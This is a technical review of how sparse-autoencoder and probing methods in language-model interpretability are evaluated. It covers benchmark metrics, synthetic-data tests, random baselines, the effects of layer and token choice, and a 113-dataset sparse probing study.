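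This example may not explain all of Chanin's result. The deletion of unrelated latents could also contribute. If a good SAE represents an attribute with one latent, a test that deletes 500 latents also removes 499 that serve other functions. A poor SAE may spread the attribute over many of the 500, so the test removes fewer unrelated latents. This would help explain why the correlation falls to −0.64 at that setting.

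TPP fails differently. When ten latents are deleted, its scores have almost no correlation with true quality for features within reach (−0.03), but a moderate correlation for features out of reach (0.42), where a good test should show none. Deleting 500 latents raises the correlation for features within reach to 0.60, but at that setting, scores on Gemma-2-2B fall during training. No setting passes both checks, and Chanin recommends that people stop using SCR and TPP.

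This weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs, since SCR and TPP were two of the metrics on which they did best. Training length may also have affected the SCR comparison. With 20 deleted latents, the setting that Karvonen and colleagues emphasise, SCR fell by 0.065 and 0.070 per billion training tokens for Chanin's two BatchTopK SAEs and rose by 0.008 for one of his Matryoshka SAEs. But Matryoshka SAEs also did best on absorption, which he didn't audit, and on RAVEL, whose main score was among the most repeatable. Their advantage is probably real, though smaller and less certain than it appeared on the original eight metrics.

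### How far synthetic data resembles a language model

Korznikov and colleagues built a simpler synthetic test. Its activations have 100 dimensions and 3,200 true features, of which about 20 are active at a time. In the more realistic of the test's two versions, the most common features are active on about one activation in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. They trained four SAE designs on this data, each with the correct number of latents and the correct L0.

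All four sparse autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, which would normally be considered reasonable reconstruction. But BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, while TopK, which allows the same number of active latents for each activation, recovered 43%.

Almost all the recovered features were common ones, because an SAE can have a fairly low reconstruction error if it learns those and approximates the rest. With this spread of frequencies, the most common 8% of the features account for about 55% of all feature activity. Learning only these may be enough to describe typical text, but a researcher looking for a rare behaviour needs the other 92%.

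The contrast was even sharper when every feature was equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, closely matched only 3 of the 3,200.

This result is less worrying if the synthetic problem is harder than the real one. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic version would only be harder, because real features are correlated. But their version has only 100 dimensions, which makes it harder in another way. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in magnitude, so 20 active features change the reading of an inactive one by about 0.1 × √20 ≈ 0.45. An active feature reads about 1, so about 40 of the 3,180 inactive features will look as strong as an active one by chance.

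Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so the typical similarity between two random directions is about 0.02. If 160 of 73,728 features are active, as in one of the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on the model, only about five inactive features will look as strong as a typical active one. By this measure, the real problem is much easier than the synthetic one. But the calculation assumes that the real features point in random directions and that the SAE has the right number of features, and nobody knows whether either assumption is true.

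Even on the same synthetic data, scores depend on the choice of metric and training settings. Korznikov and colleagues also tested their four designs on SynthSAEBench, where a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 20 scored 0.32 for similarity to the true features. Chanin's trained SAEs, which included BatchTopK ones, all scored above 0.55 on the same data. Chanin used the benchmark's recommended training settings, while Korznikov and colleagues kept their own. Chanin also averaged over matched pairs, which leaves out every true feature without a match. Korznikov and colleagues seem to have averaged over the true features, so each feature the SAE misses lowers their score.

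It is unclear whether TopK's success on synthetic data carries over to real activations. Korznikov and colleagues found that, on real activations, partly random versions of TopK did nearly as well as a fully trained one on the usual metrics. They conclude that its earlier success was an artefact of the synthetic setting. This inference is weaker than it looks, because it relies on metrics that they themselves say can't establish whether a model has learned features. TopK might have recovered more of Gemma's features than the other designs without those metrics showing it.

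### SAEs with random parts

To test how much of a benchmark score depends on what an SAE has learned, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs in which one part stays at or near its random starting values. In a frozen decoder, the directions never change. In a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. A frozen encoder keeps the random weights that determine what each latent responds to, so training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.

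The main reported finding is that the random baselines match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. The match is less consistent in the fuller results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, k = 1 | Probing, k = 5 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
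| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder scores 0.69 on probing, and the soft-frozen decoder scores 0.73 on RAVEL. Neither comes close to the trained SAE on both tests.

Sparse probing also never uses the decoder, which makes the probing figure less surprising. Chanin demonstrated this by shuffling the decoder of a trained SAE so that every latent had another latent's direction. Steering with that SAE would add the wrong vectors, but its sparse-probing accuracy only fell from 0.858 to 0.857, and its interpretability score didn't change. Its score on RAVEL, which uses the decoder, fell from 0.70 to 0.29.

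When the decoder is frozen, the part that the probe reads can therefore still learn. Even so, an encoder trained to work with random directions does notably well. But the frozen encoder is the fairer baseline for this test, and at k = 5 it scores 0.73, compared with 0.85 for the trained SAE. Chanin's random encoder, tested on a different SAE, scores 0.74, compared with 0.86 for the trained one.

Sparse probing can distinguish a trained encoder from a random one, but the useful range of accuracy starts at about 0.74 instead of 0.5, because with tens of thousands of random latents to choose from, a few will correlate with almost any concept. An accuracy of 0.75 is therefore near the bottom of the useful range, even though it is halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

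The soft-frozen decoder is less random than it sounds. If u is a random starting direction and f is a feature direction perpendicular to it, the direction 0.8u + 0.6f satisfies the constraint, because its similarity to u is 0.8. But its similarity to f is 0.6, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that such a decoder has essentially no chance of containing a direction with a similarity of at least 0.8 to a given feature, but every latent could still move a long way towards a feature. When they tightened the constraint to 0.95, which allows a similarity to f of only about 0.3, the RAVEL score dropped from 0.73 to 0.68. This is still close to the trained SAE's 0.72, so their criticism of RAVEL still holds, though less strongly.

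The interpretability result is also limited, because it comes from a single run on 200 latents with the soft-frozen decoder. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7.

Noise also makes it hard to conclude that two SAEs perform equally well. The gap of 0.03 between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder at k = 1 is smaller than the 0.035 that Chanin's rule requires for single runs. Korznikov and colleagues used three training runs for each type of SAE and didn't find the gap statistically significant either. The trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of their 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. So training usually helps, but by less than one would expect if these scores were good evidence that an SAE had found the model's features.

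The layer also changes the comparison. For JumpReLU SAEs, in which each latent has its own learned threshold, the trained SAE beat the best baseline on single-latent probing by only 0.002 at layer 12 but by 0.077 at layer 19. A paper that tested only layer 12 would therefore miss the benefit of training that appears at layer 19.

RAVEL shows the opposite pattern. At layer 12, the BatchTopK scores range from 0.40 to 0.73. At layer 19, they are all between 0.49 and 0.51, whether or not the SAE is random. A RAVEL score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves the other facts unchanged, so an edit that does nothing would score 0.5. The model has probably moved most of the information about the city to later tokens by layer 19, as with the spelling information in the absorption test. The baselines score about the same as the trained SAE at that layer because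 the test can hardly measure anything there.

### Random models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They replaced the learned weights of Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random ones and trained ordinary SAEs on the activations. The randomised models have learned nothing about language, so their activations can't contain learned concepts.

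In many settings, the SAEs got similar scores for reconstruction and automated interpretability whether the model was trained or random. The trained model's advantage was clearer at 70 million parameters and shrank as the models grew. The interpretability test could still detect a complete lack of structure. Scores fell to roughly chance when Heap and colleagues fed a trained model random noise in place of each token, with different noise each time the same word appeared.

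A likely explanation is that a random network still preserves which token it received. An SAE can then learn a latent that is active only on "room". A language model will describe that latent as "the word room", and the latent will get a high score because this description predicts its activity very well. But the latent does not distinguish between the meanings of "room" in "living room" and "room for improvement".

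Heap and colleagues found a measure that does separate trained models from random ones. For each latent, they computed the entropy of its activity over tokens, which is low if it responds to a single token and high if it responds to many. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, while in random ones it tended to be lower and didn't rise in the same way. High entropy alone doesn't make a latent meaningful, since the model that received noise had the highest entropy.

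In the March 2025 update to SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues reported that SAEs trained on the real Pythia-1B generally scored significantly higher than SAEs trained on a random version of it, except on TPP. This partly contradicts the result from Heap and colleagues, and the choice of metrics may explain much of the disagreement. SAEBench includes tests on concepts such as sentiment and professions, which a random model has had no chance to learn, while Heap and colleagues concentrated on reconstruction and descriptions of latents.

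Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading too much into their comparison, because they designed most of the metrics to compare SAEs on the same model. For example, TPP measures how far a probe's accuracy falls, and probes on a random model start from a much lower accuracy.

The entropy result also suggests that the choice of layer matters when researchers use random models as a baseline. In the early layers of a trained model, many latents respond to single tokens, much as they do in a random model. Researchers who compare only these layers could easily miss the more abstract features that appear later.

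## The same methods tested at other layers and on other data

Most of the SAE results so far come from one layer of each model. *The Model Organism Lottery* tested the same methods at two or three layers of the same models, and some results changed completely. The study uses models with planted quirks, called model organisms. One group was given eight false facts about baking cakes, another a preference for Italian food, and a third a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turns to the military.

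For each quirk, the researchers trained seven versions of OLMo2-1B, a small open model with 16 layers, and later did the same with Gemma 3 1B. Six versions were trained on example conversations, on documents (such as news articles) that contain the quirk, or on pairs of answers in which the preferred answer shows it, each with and without unrelated data mixed in. The seventh used integrated training, which is meant to be more realistic and puts the quirk into less than 2.5% of the preference data from OLMo's original training. The researchers also adjusted the training so that versions with the same quirk showed it about equally often, since otherwise a method might do better on one version just because that version mentions submarines more.

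They then tried to find the quirks with four methods, mostly by comparing each organism's activations with those of the model it came from. An activation oracle is a second language model that answers questions about activations. For steering, they added the average difference between the two models' activations to the organism's activations while it answered unrelated prompts, then checked its answers for signs of the quirk. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens both turn the difference into a list of likely words.

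How easily a method found a quirk depended heavily on the recipe, even though the quirk was equally strong across recipes. Integrated training gave some of the lowest scores for oracles and steering. Scores fell further when the researchers trained a fresh model on an organism's answers, with the oracles' average accuracy dropping from 41.1% to 16.3%. The ranking of the recipes mostly didn't carry over from one quirk to another, or reliably from OLMo to Gemma. Random variation in training is unlikely to explain these results, because shuffling the training data made little difference, though the researchers checked this only for the cake quirk. A method's score on organisms from a single recipe therefore partly reflects the recipe.

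### Middle and late layers

The logit lens shows the effect of the layer most clearly. After its last layer, a language model multiplies the activation by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies that matrix to the activation at an earlier layer, or here to the difference between two models' activations at that layer. The researchers scored it by the total probability of quirk-related tokens among the 100 most likely tokens at each position. These are the scores for the submarine quirk at the middle layer and the last two layers of OLMo.

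| Training recipe | Layer 7 | Layer 14 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 0.0001 | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| Preference pairs, mixed | 0.0002 | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| Preference pairs, unmixed | 0.0003 | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| Conversations, mixed | 0.0005 | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Conversations, unmixed | 0.0004 | 0.003 | 0.687 |

Someone who had tested only layer 7 would have concluded that the logit lens doesn't work. Its failure there is less surprising because its matrix is made for the format of the last layer, and a middle layer may represent submarines along a different direction.

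The version trained on unmixed conversations scores lowest of the five at layer 14 and highest at layer 15, so testing one layer later changes which recipe appears to hide the quirk best.

The Jacobian lens corrects for how representations change between layers, which should help it most in early and middle layers. At layer 15, the last layer, it is identical to the logit lens by construction, so comparing the two there would always show no difference, however much the correction helps at other layers.

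Steering has no single best layer either. In OLMo, it worked considerably better at middle layers for the Italian food quirk and at later layers for the submarine quirk. The submarine quirk is almost a single word, so perhaps steering at a late layer can put it straight into the output, while a preference for Italian food needs further layers to turn it into particular dishes. Nobody has tested this explanation. The oracles did well at both layer 7 and layer 14, but their results at the two layers often differed widely, with no obvious pattern.

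The paper's main scores use the best layer for each model, out of two for the oracles and three for the other methods. Choosing the best layer inflates the score, but with only three layers the inflation averages no more than about 0.85 standard deviations of the measurement error. The differences between recipes are often much larger than that, so the main finding still holds. However, one exception to the integrated recipe's usual difficulty may not be real. The integrated version of the Italian-food quirk scored relatively high with the logit lens, but its best score (0.024) comes from layer 7, where the paper's appendix reports no signal above noise for this quirk.

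The researchers tested only one ready-made SAE, at layer 22 of Gemma's 26. On prompts unrelated to the quirks, only one of 12 versions scored above the noise, but on prompts about military topics, all five submarine versions did. The researchers left SAEs out of their main results and say that their conclusions apply only to this setup. That caution is right, since the logit lens would have looked just as poor if they had tried it only at layer 7.

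### Finding a fact and changing it

In 2023, many researchers assumed that the best layer for changing a fact would be the layer where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, using 652 facts that it knew. To locate a fact, they used causal tracing. The model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Random noise on the words "Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. The researcher then copies part of the original computation at one layer back into the noisy run and measures how much of the probability returns:

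tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_original − p_noisy)

If the probability rises to 0.47, the effect is about 0.51, and the researcher concludes that the restored part carries much of the fact.

Hase and colleagues then edited the model's weights to replace each fact with a false one. At layer 6, the editing method's default, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

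The choice of layer matters less than the 94.7% figure suggests. Edits scored above 96% on average at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so most of that variance probably comes from poor results at the last layer. Near-perfect scores also leave little variation for causal tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, measures and models. They also designed a version of the editing task to match causal tracing as closely as possible. The tracing effect predicted success to some extent on that task, but always choosing an early-to-middle layer still worked better.

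The Italian-food organisms are a more recent example of the same gap. Steering worked best at layer 7, where the logit lens showed no signal above noise, so a researcher who used the lens to decide where to steer would have picked a less effective layer.

### Reading several layers at once

One way to avoid picking a layer is to use many of them. A crosscoder, a design that researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024, is an SAE with one set of latents for several layers. In the notation used earlier, with x₁ to x_L as the activations of one token at L layers:

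z = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + … + E_L x_L + b)

x̂ₗ = Dₗz + cₗ for each layer l

Training a crosscoder reduces the reconstruction errors of all the layers together. Each latent has a separate decoder column for every layer, and the length of that column shows how strongly the latent contributes there. If a model builds up the idea of a living room over layers 8 to 14, a crosscoder can represent it with one latent, while separate SAEs might need seven, one for each layer.

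A researcher training a crosscoder still has to choose which layers to include and how much weight to give each one. Activations tend to have larger norms in later layers. If one layer's activations are three times as large as another's, the same relative error adds nine times as much to the squared-error loss, so without rescaling, the crosscoder mostly learns to reconstruct the later layer. Researchers have to choose layers again when steering, because each latent has a different vector for every layer.

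A fair comparison also has to give the dense probe the same layers, which can lower its AUC. Suppose only one of five layers carries the concept, with a separation of 3, and each layer has 2,000 dimensions. With 100 examples per class, the simple dense probe from the earlier calculation has an AUC of 0.82 if it uses only that layer. If it uses all five, it has to learn 10,000 weights, and its AUC falls to 0.67. Choosing the layer on validation data may therefore work better than combining all five, at least when labels are scarce.

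Causal tracing involves a similar hidden choice, which is how many neighbouring layers to restore together. In practice researchers restore several, and Hase and colleagues used five by default. With five, a fact traced to layer 6 is located only to somewhere in layers 4 to 8.

### Which token the effect comes from

Even with the layer fixed, a latent can be active at hundreds of tokens, and a researcher who wants to know what it does has to pick some of them. The usual test is ablation, which deletes the latent's contribution at one token and measures how much the model's next-token prediction changes:

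effect = Σ p log(p / p′)

This is the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities p before the deletion with the probabilities p′ after it, summed over all possible next tokens.

Suppose a living-room latent is active at both "living" and "room". Deleting it at "living" might lower the probability of "room" from 0.8 to 0.5. If we treat all other tokens as one alternative, the effect is about 0.19. Deleting it at "room" is too late to change that prediction, but it might lower the probability of a full stop from 0.6 to 0.55, an effect of only 0.005.

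Researchers usually measure a latent's effect at the token where the latent is most active. Noël (2026) points out in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* that the token tested therefore depends on the SAE. If one SAE's latent is slightly more active at "living" and another's at "room", the first latent will seem far more important, even if both would have the same effect at the same token.

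To see how often this happens, Noël trained six SAEs from the same random starting point, so that a given latent should mean roughly the same thing in each. They differed in one training choice, such as the learning rate or the number of active latents. On average, two of these SAEs picked the same token for only 13.9% of latents in Gemma-2-2B and 11.3% in Gemma 3 1B. Random picks among the tokens where the latent is active would agree 3.5% of the time on Gemma-2-2B, so the SAEs agree more often than chance, but not often enough to make their scores comparable.

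Noël then measured all six SAEs at the same tokens. The share of variance that came from SAEs disagreeing about particular latents fell from 7.6% to about zero on Gemma-2-2B, and from 11.9% to 2.4% on Gemma 3 1B. A second way of choosing the common tokens gave 6.3% on Gemma 3 1B, so the size of the drop also depends partly on that choice. The comparison also leaves out latents that never fire at the same token in all six SAEs, which were 45% of the latents on one model and 65% on the other.

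Agreement on Gemma-2-2B fell from 18.1% to 10.0% as the test corpus grew from 96 to 1,536 sequences, because there were more tokens to choose from. SAEs released by Google also disagree. Among six for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, no pair agreed on the token for more than 48% of their matched latents. It isn't known whether using a common token removes the disagreement between SAEs of that quality, since Noël's own SAEs were trained on only 12 million tokens.

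Measuring SAEs on the same token makes them comparable, but a latent's effect still varies from token to token. About two thirds of the variance in Noël's measurements was between tokens for the same latent, and neither the token's position in the text nor the latent's activation there explained much of it. Researchers who want to measure a latent's importance should therefore average its effect over many shared tokens.

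This also affects how to read studies of layers. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) deleted latents that respond to a single token in eight combinations of model and SAE. The deletion made the target token less likely in all eight, by an amount that depended partly on the SAE family. They also report a strong correlation with layer depth (0.81), which Noël re-examined and found no reason to doubt. But of the five papers Noël checked, four, including this one, don't state the token at which they measured, and the fifth used a hand-picked token.

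Noël found that dividing each effect by the size of the change to the activation can also reverse a comparison with a random baseline. Noël tested whether the rarest latents of a trained SAE have larger effects than similar latents in a random one. The trained latents had about 0.68 times the effect of the random ones in the raw scores, but 1.69 times the effect after the division.

### Meanings that change with the dataset

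Before SAEs became popular, researchers already knew that looking only at the strongest activations can be misleading. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model. In a dataset of Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 were all about the meaning of a song. In Wikipedia passages they described dated historical events, and in novels they described people taking things out of bags and pockets. Anyone who used only one of these datasets would have reached a clear but misleading conclusion about what the neuron responds to.

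Across four datasets, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons. Annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the top-ten lists for neurons and 82% of those for random directions, compared with 14% of random sets of sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues' explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction will often share a topic. Different datasets occupy different regions, so the topic changes with the dataset.

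*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the neurons it studies may escape the illusion because they each predict one particular next token and the text comes from a varied collection. That is plausible for such neurons, but the paper accepts that the problem could return if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text. The living-room latent that failed on French sentences shows the same dependence on the data.

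Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared the latents active at a noun with and without adjectives in front of it. Some of the noun's latents disappeared when adjectives were added, whereas one would expect "yellow shovel" to keep the latents for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". The change in the active set also matched poorly with how much the meaning had changed for a person. They also tested whether shared latents group words into human categories at different layers. In many settings, the best SAE result was below the best result from ordinary embeddings, so the choice of layer doesn't seem to explain the difference.

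In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) changed the dataset while keeping the model and the interpretability methods fixed. They explained a scene-recognition model with two sets of labelled images, ADE20k and Pascal, and 60 of 123 neurons got very different labels. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled a pool-table neuron with ADE20k and a horse neuron with Pascal. This may be partly because some concepts are more common in one dataset than in the other. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of those in ADE20k.

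They also trained a vector for each of 32 concepts on each dataset, much like a linear probe. The vectors detected their concepts fairly well, with an average AUC above 0.85, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078. Two vectors can differ this much and both be good detectors. In the earlier example of a concept spread over 100 latents, one probe could use 50 of them and a second probe the other 50. Their directions would be perpendicular, yet each would have an AUC of 0.93. However, steering with one would change entirely different latents than steering with the other, so a researcher who took her vector from one dataset could get very different results from a colleague who used the other.

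### Slightly harder questions

A test can also make a method look good by including only extreme cases. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) asked people to predict the behaviour of individual units in nine image models. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely did, then had to say which of two new images activated it more. The example images were either real photographs or synthetic images optimised to activate the unit.

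In the easiest version, the two new images were the most and least activating ones in the dataset. With photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Zimmermann and colleagues then repeated the test for two models with new images from around the 99th percentile of activation. Scores dropped sharply when the examples were photographs and fell close to chance when they were synthetic images.

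A drop like this could make the methods look worse than they are if a unit responded to one thing at its highest activations and to something else at slightly lower ones. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for separate peaks in the activations and found a single smooth distribution, which makes that explanation less likely. The units that people understood best in the easy version of the test weren't reliably the ones they understood best in the harder version. So the difficulty of the test changed both how good the explanations looked and which units seemed interpretable.

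Their results for layers are a counterexample to the rest of this section. For most of the nine models, a layer's depth was only weakly related to how well people understood its units. In the other two, which were trained on a much larger collection of captioned images, people understood the later layers better.

### Which tasks count towards the average

A benchmark usually averages over several tasks, and the winner can depend on which ones are included. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) took the scores of about 55 language models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a popular benchmark at the time, and ranked the models using only four tasks at a time. Across the 70 possible choices of four tasks, six different models came first, and there were almost 60 different top-three rankings.

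Some of the 55 strong models will be nearly tied, so this exaggerates the risk in a comparison of two methods. But a later paper, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), found that an unlucky choice of tasks can still badly distort a ranking. It checks how well small sets of tasks reproduce the ranking of AI agents on the full benchmark. Random sets usually did well, but on one benchmark the worst case had a correlation of −0.19 with the full ranking. Tasks of medium difficulty were much safer, provided there were enough of them. That fits the results from synthetic data, where tests that were too easy ranked the SAEs badly. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) treats the choice of datasets as an optimisation problem, with the aim of preserving the ranking.

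When comparing two methods, the simplest way to avoid a ranking that depends on which datasets were chosen is to use many of them. Suppose SAE probes are better than a baseline by 0.01 AUC on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.05 across datasets. The baseline would still have the higher average AUC about 29% of the time with eight random datasets, and about 2% of the time with 113.

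This only averages out differences between datasets. If all 113 use the same layer, and that layer lowers the SAE probes' scores by 0.02 on every dataset, the baseline will win the comparison about 98% of the time, and adding more datasets would make this wrong answer look more certain.

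## The sparse probing study: 113 datasets at one layer

Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether a researcher who already has a set of ordinary probes would classify text more accurately if she could also use SAE probes.

The researchers collected 113 datasets in which every text has a yes-or-no label. In some, the probe has to identify a fact about a named person or place, such as whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a place is in Manhattan. In others, it has to recognise happy tweets, Python code, spam or wrong answers to science questions. The researchers also included tasks they expected to be hard, such as identifying front-page headlines and logical entailment. The prompts are between 5 and 1,024 tokens long, and in most experiments every probe reads only the last token.

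The baselines were five kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations: logistic regression, PCA regression, k-nearest neighbours (which predicts a label from those of the most similar training activations), XGBoost (which combines many small decision trees) and a small neural network. The six SAE probes were all k-sparse probes using logistic regression, one for each combination of k (16 or 128) and SAE size (about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million latents).

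The "quiver of arrows" test then selects the method that does best on validation data, first from the baselines alone and then with SAE probes added, and compares the test AUC of the two selections. If a baseline is still selected after the SAE probes are added, the gain is zero, so only datasets where an SAE probe is selected can contribute a nonzero gain to the average.

### Results in five conditions

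With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe replaced the baseline on 14 of the 113 datasets, but its test AUC on those 14 was slightly lower on average than the baseline's. The SAE probes did no better in the four harder conditions.

| Condition | What varied | Comparison | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver of arrows | No improvement |
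| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Quiver of arrows | No improvement |
| Label noise | Up to 50% of training labels flipped | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | SAE probe worse |
| Changed inputs | Altered test texts for 8 datasets | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | SAE probe worse |

With very few examples, most methods had a perfect validation score, and Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties in favour of the SAE probes. The result for the smallest samples is therefore close to a direct comparison, and an average advantage for SAE probes would have appeared in it.

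The imbalance test stops at 5% positives, which is a mild imbalance for someone trying to detect a rare behaviour. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained spam probes on 1 to 10 positive examples and 1,750 negative ones. For their five best probes, this raised average AUC by 0.045 over training on equal numbers of each. But they were testing whether the extra negatives help, not whether SAE probes beat dense ones.

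The quiver doesn't work for label noise or changed inputs because the validation data no longer resembles the test data, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared two fixed probes. To change the inputs, they translated three datasets, altered names or substituted cartoon characters in some tasks about historical figures, and used existing harder versions of two language tests. The SAE probes often lost more accuracy than logistic regression did.

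They investigated whether the SAE probes had relied on irrelevant latents or whether the relevant latents had not carried over to the new text. For the living-room task, they took the eight latents that differed most between the classes, had one language model describe them and another rank the descriptions by relevance. Keeping only the top latent, 122774, raised the AUC on French text by just 0.024, so irrelevant latents were a small part of the problem. The main problem was that latent 122774 itself failed on French text.

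The latent's AUC of 0.64 on the French text may overstate its performance. It isn't active on the French phrase, so the score probably comes from something else in the translated sentences. The latent that the model ranked last, whose description mentions laboratory equipment, scored 0.65. An AUC measured on 300 sentences has an error of about 0.03, so the two latents did equally well.

### Choices that helped or hurt the SAE probes

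Kantamneni and colleagues gave the SAE probes one small advantage. They trained probes on every available SAE at layer 20 and found that the number of latents mattered little, while a higher L0 and a larger k improved test scores. They then used the SAE with the highest L0 at each of the three sizes. This choice, based on test scores, is the leakage of test data mentioned earlier, and it could have inflated the SAE probes' results only slightly.

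Most of the other choices in the study put the SAE probes at a disadvantage. On almost every dataset, the AUC kept rising as k went from 1 to 512, but the main experiments stopped at 128. The changed-inputs test used an SAE with an L0 of 114 because its latents already had descriptions, although an SAE of the same size with an L0 of 193 was available. The study also used five kinds of classifier on the raw activations but only one on the latents.

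The rule for picking latents may also have lowered the accuracy of the k = 16 probes. Suppose latent A averages 10 on positive texts and 8 on negative ones, with a standard deviation of 20, while latent B averages 1 on positive texts and 0 on negative ones, with a standard deviation of 0.3. B separates the classes far better, but the rule picks A because its averages differ by 2 instead of 1. Tyagi and Heimersheim note this weakness and report that Kantamneni and colleagues got better results for k below 32 when they corrected for it.

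One of the six SAE probes may win on validation data by luck, but choosing from the quiver by validation score also shrinks small advantages. Suppose an SAE probe has a true AUC of 0.81, the best baseline has 0.80, and each validation score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The SAE probe will have the higher validation score only about 59% of the time, so the expected gain is 0.006 instead of 0.01. The smaller gain is realistic for a practitioner who has to choose a probe this way, but it makes a real advantage harder to detect.

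Kantamneni and colleagues therefore also compared the best SAE probe with the baseline, and the SAE probe still did worse on average. Using only one classifier probably mattered little, since logistic regression was usually the best baseline too. A larger k and a better selection rule would probably narrow the gap. When data is plentiful, though, they would be very unlikely to reverse it, because even a probe on a perfect SAE could only match a dense linear probe.

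### Reading every token

The probes described so far use only the last token, where a relevant latent may no longer be active. Kantamneni and colleagues tried to fix this with max-pooling, which gives the SAE probe each latent's highest value anywhere in the text.

Last-token SAE probes beat the last-token baseline on 2.2% of datasets. With max-pooling, the win rate rose to 19.6%, but the comparison was no longer even, because the SAE probe now used the whole text while the baseline still used only the last token.

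Max-pooling the raw activations doesn't make the comparison fair. A latent is at zero on most tokens, so a high value anywhere in the text usually means that its concept appeared. A single dimension of the raw activation mixes many features, and its highest value may come from a token that has nothing to do with the concept. Kantamneni and colleagues instead gave the dense probe a way to learn which tokens to read:

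score = Σₜ aₜ(xₜ·v), where aₜ = exp(xₜ·q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ·q)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t. The vector v detects the concept, as in an ordinary dense probe. The vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and the weights aₜ add up to 1. For the living-room sentence, training could find a q that puts most of the weight on "room". This is called an attention-pooled probe because language models use a similar mechanism, attention, to move information between tokens.

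The SAE win rate fell to 8.7% once the baselines included this probe. The paper gives the number of datasets as 60, but its results table lists 46, and the three percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 of those 46. The counts also match the table if a win requires a lead of more than 0.005 AUC.

Averages calculated from the same table give a different result from the win rates. The SAE rows below are for the higher-L0 SAE of the two in that table, and the last three columns are individual tasks.

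| Probe | Average of 46 | Hate speech | Happy tweets | Everyday physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, last token | 0.934 | 0.722 | 0.787 | 0.885 |
| SAE, last token | 0.919 | 0.674 | 0.759 | 0.854 |
| SAE, max-pooled | 0.924 | 0.788 | 0.853 | 0.790 |
| Dense, attention-pooled | 0.940 | 0.812 | 0.851 | 0.903 |

Max-pooling raised the average score of SAE probes by only 0.005, so they still scored below a dense probe that uses a single token. It helped a lot on hate speech and happy tweets, where a telling word can appear anywhere in the text, but lowered scores on the physics questions. Someone who tested only tweets would have concluded that SAE probes clearly beat last-token probes.

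The win rates also make the SAE probes look worse than they are. On 21 of the 46 datasets, the last-token dense probe already scores 0.99 or higher, so an SAE probe could hardly beat it. These easy datasets also bring the average scores closer together, just as easy tests on synthetic data did not distinguish good SAEs from bad ones.

### Studies in which SAE probes came out ahead

In preliminary work at Anthropic, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*) had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAEs. They used activations from the middle layer to train classifiers to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons. A language model had written most of the prompts. On the synthetic test sets, max-pooled SAE features matched or slightly outperformed raw activations. On prompts written by people, raw activations at the last token did best.

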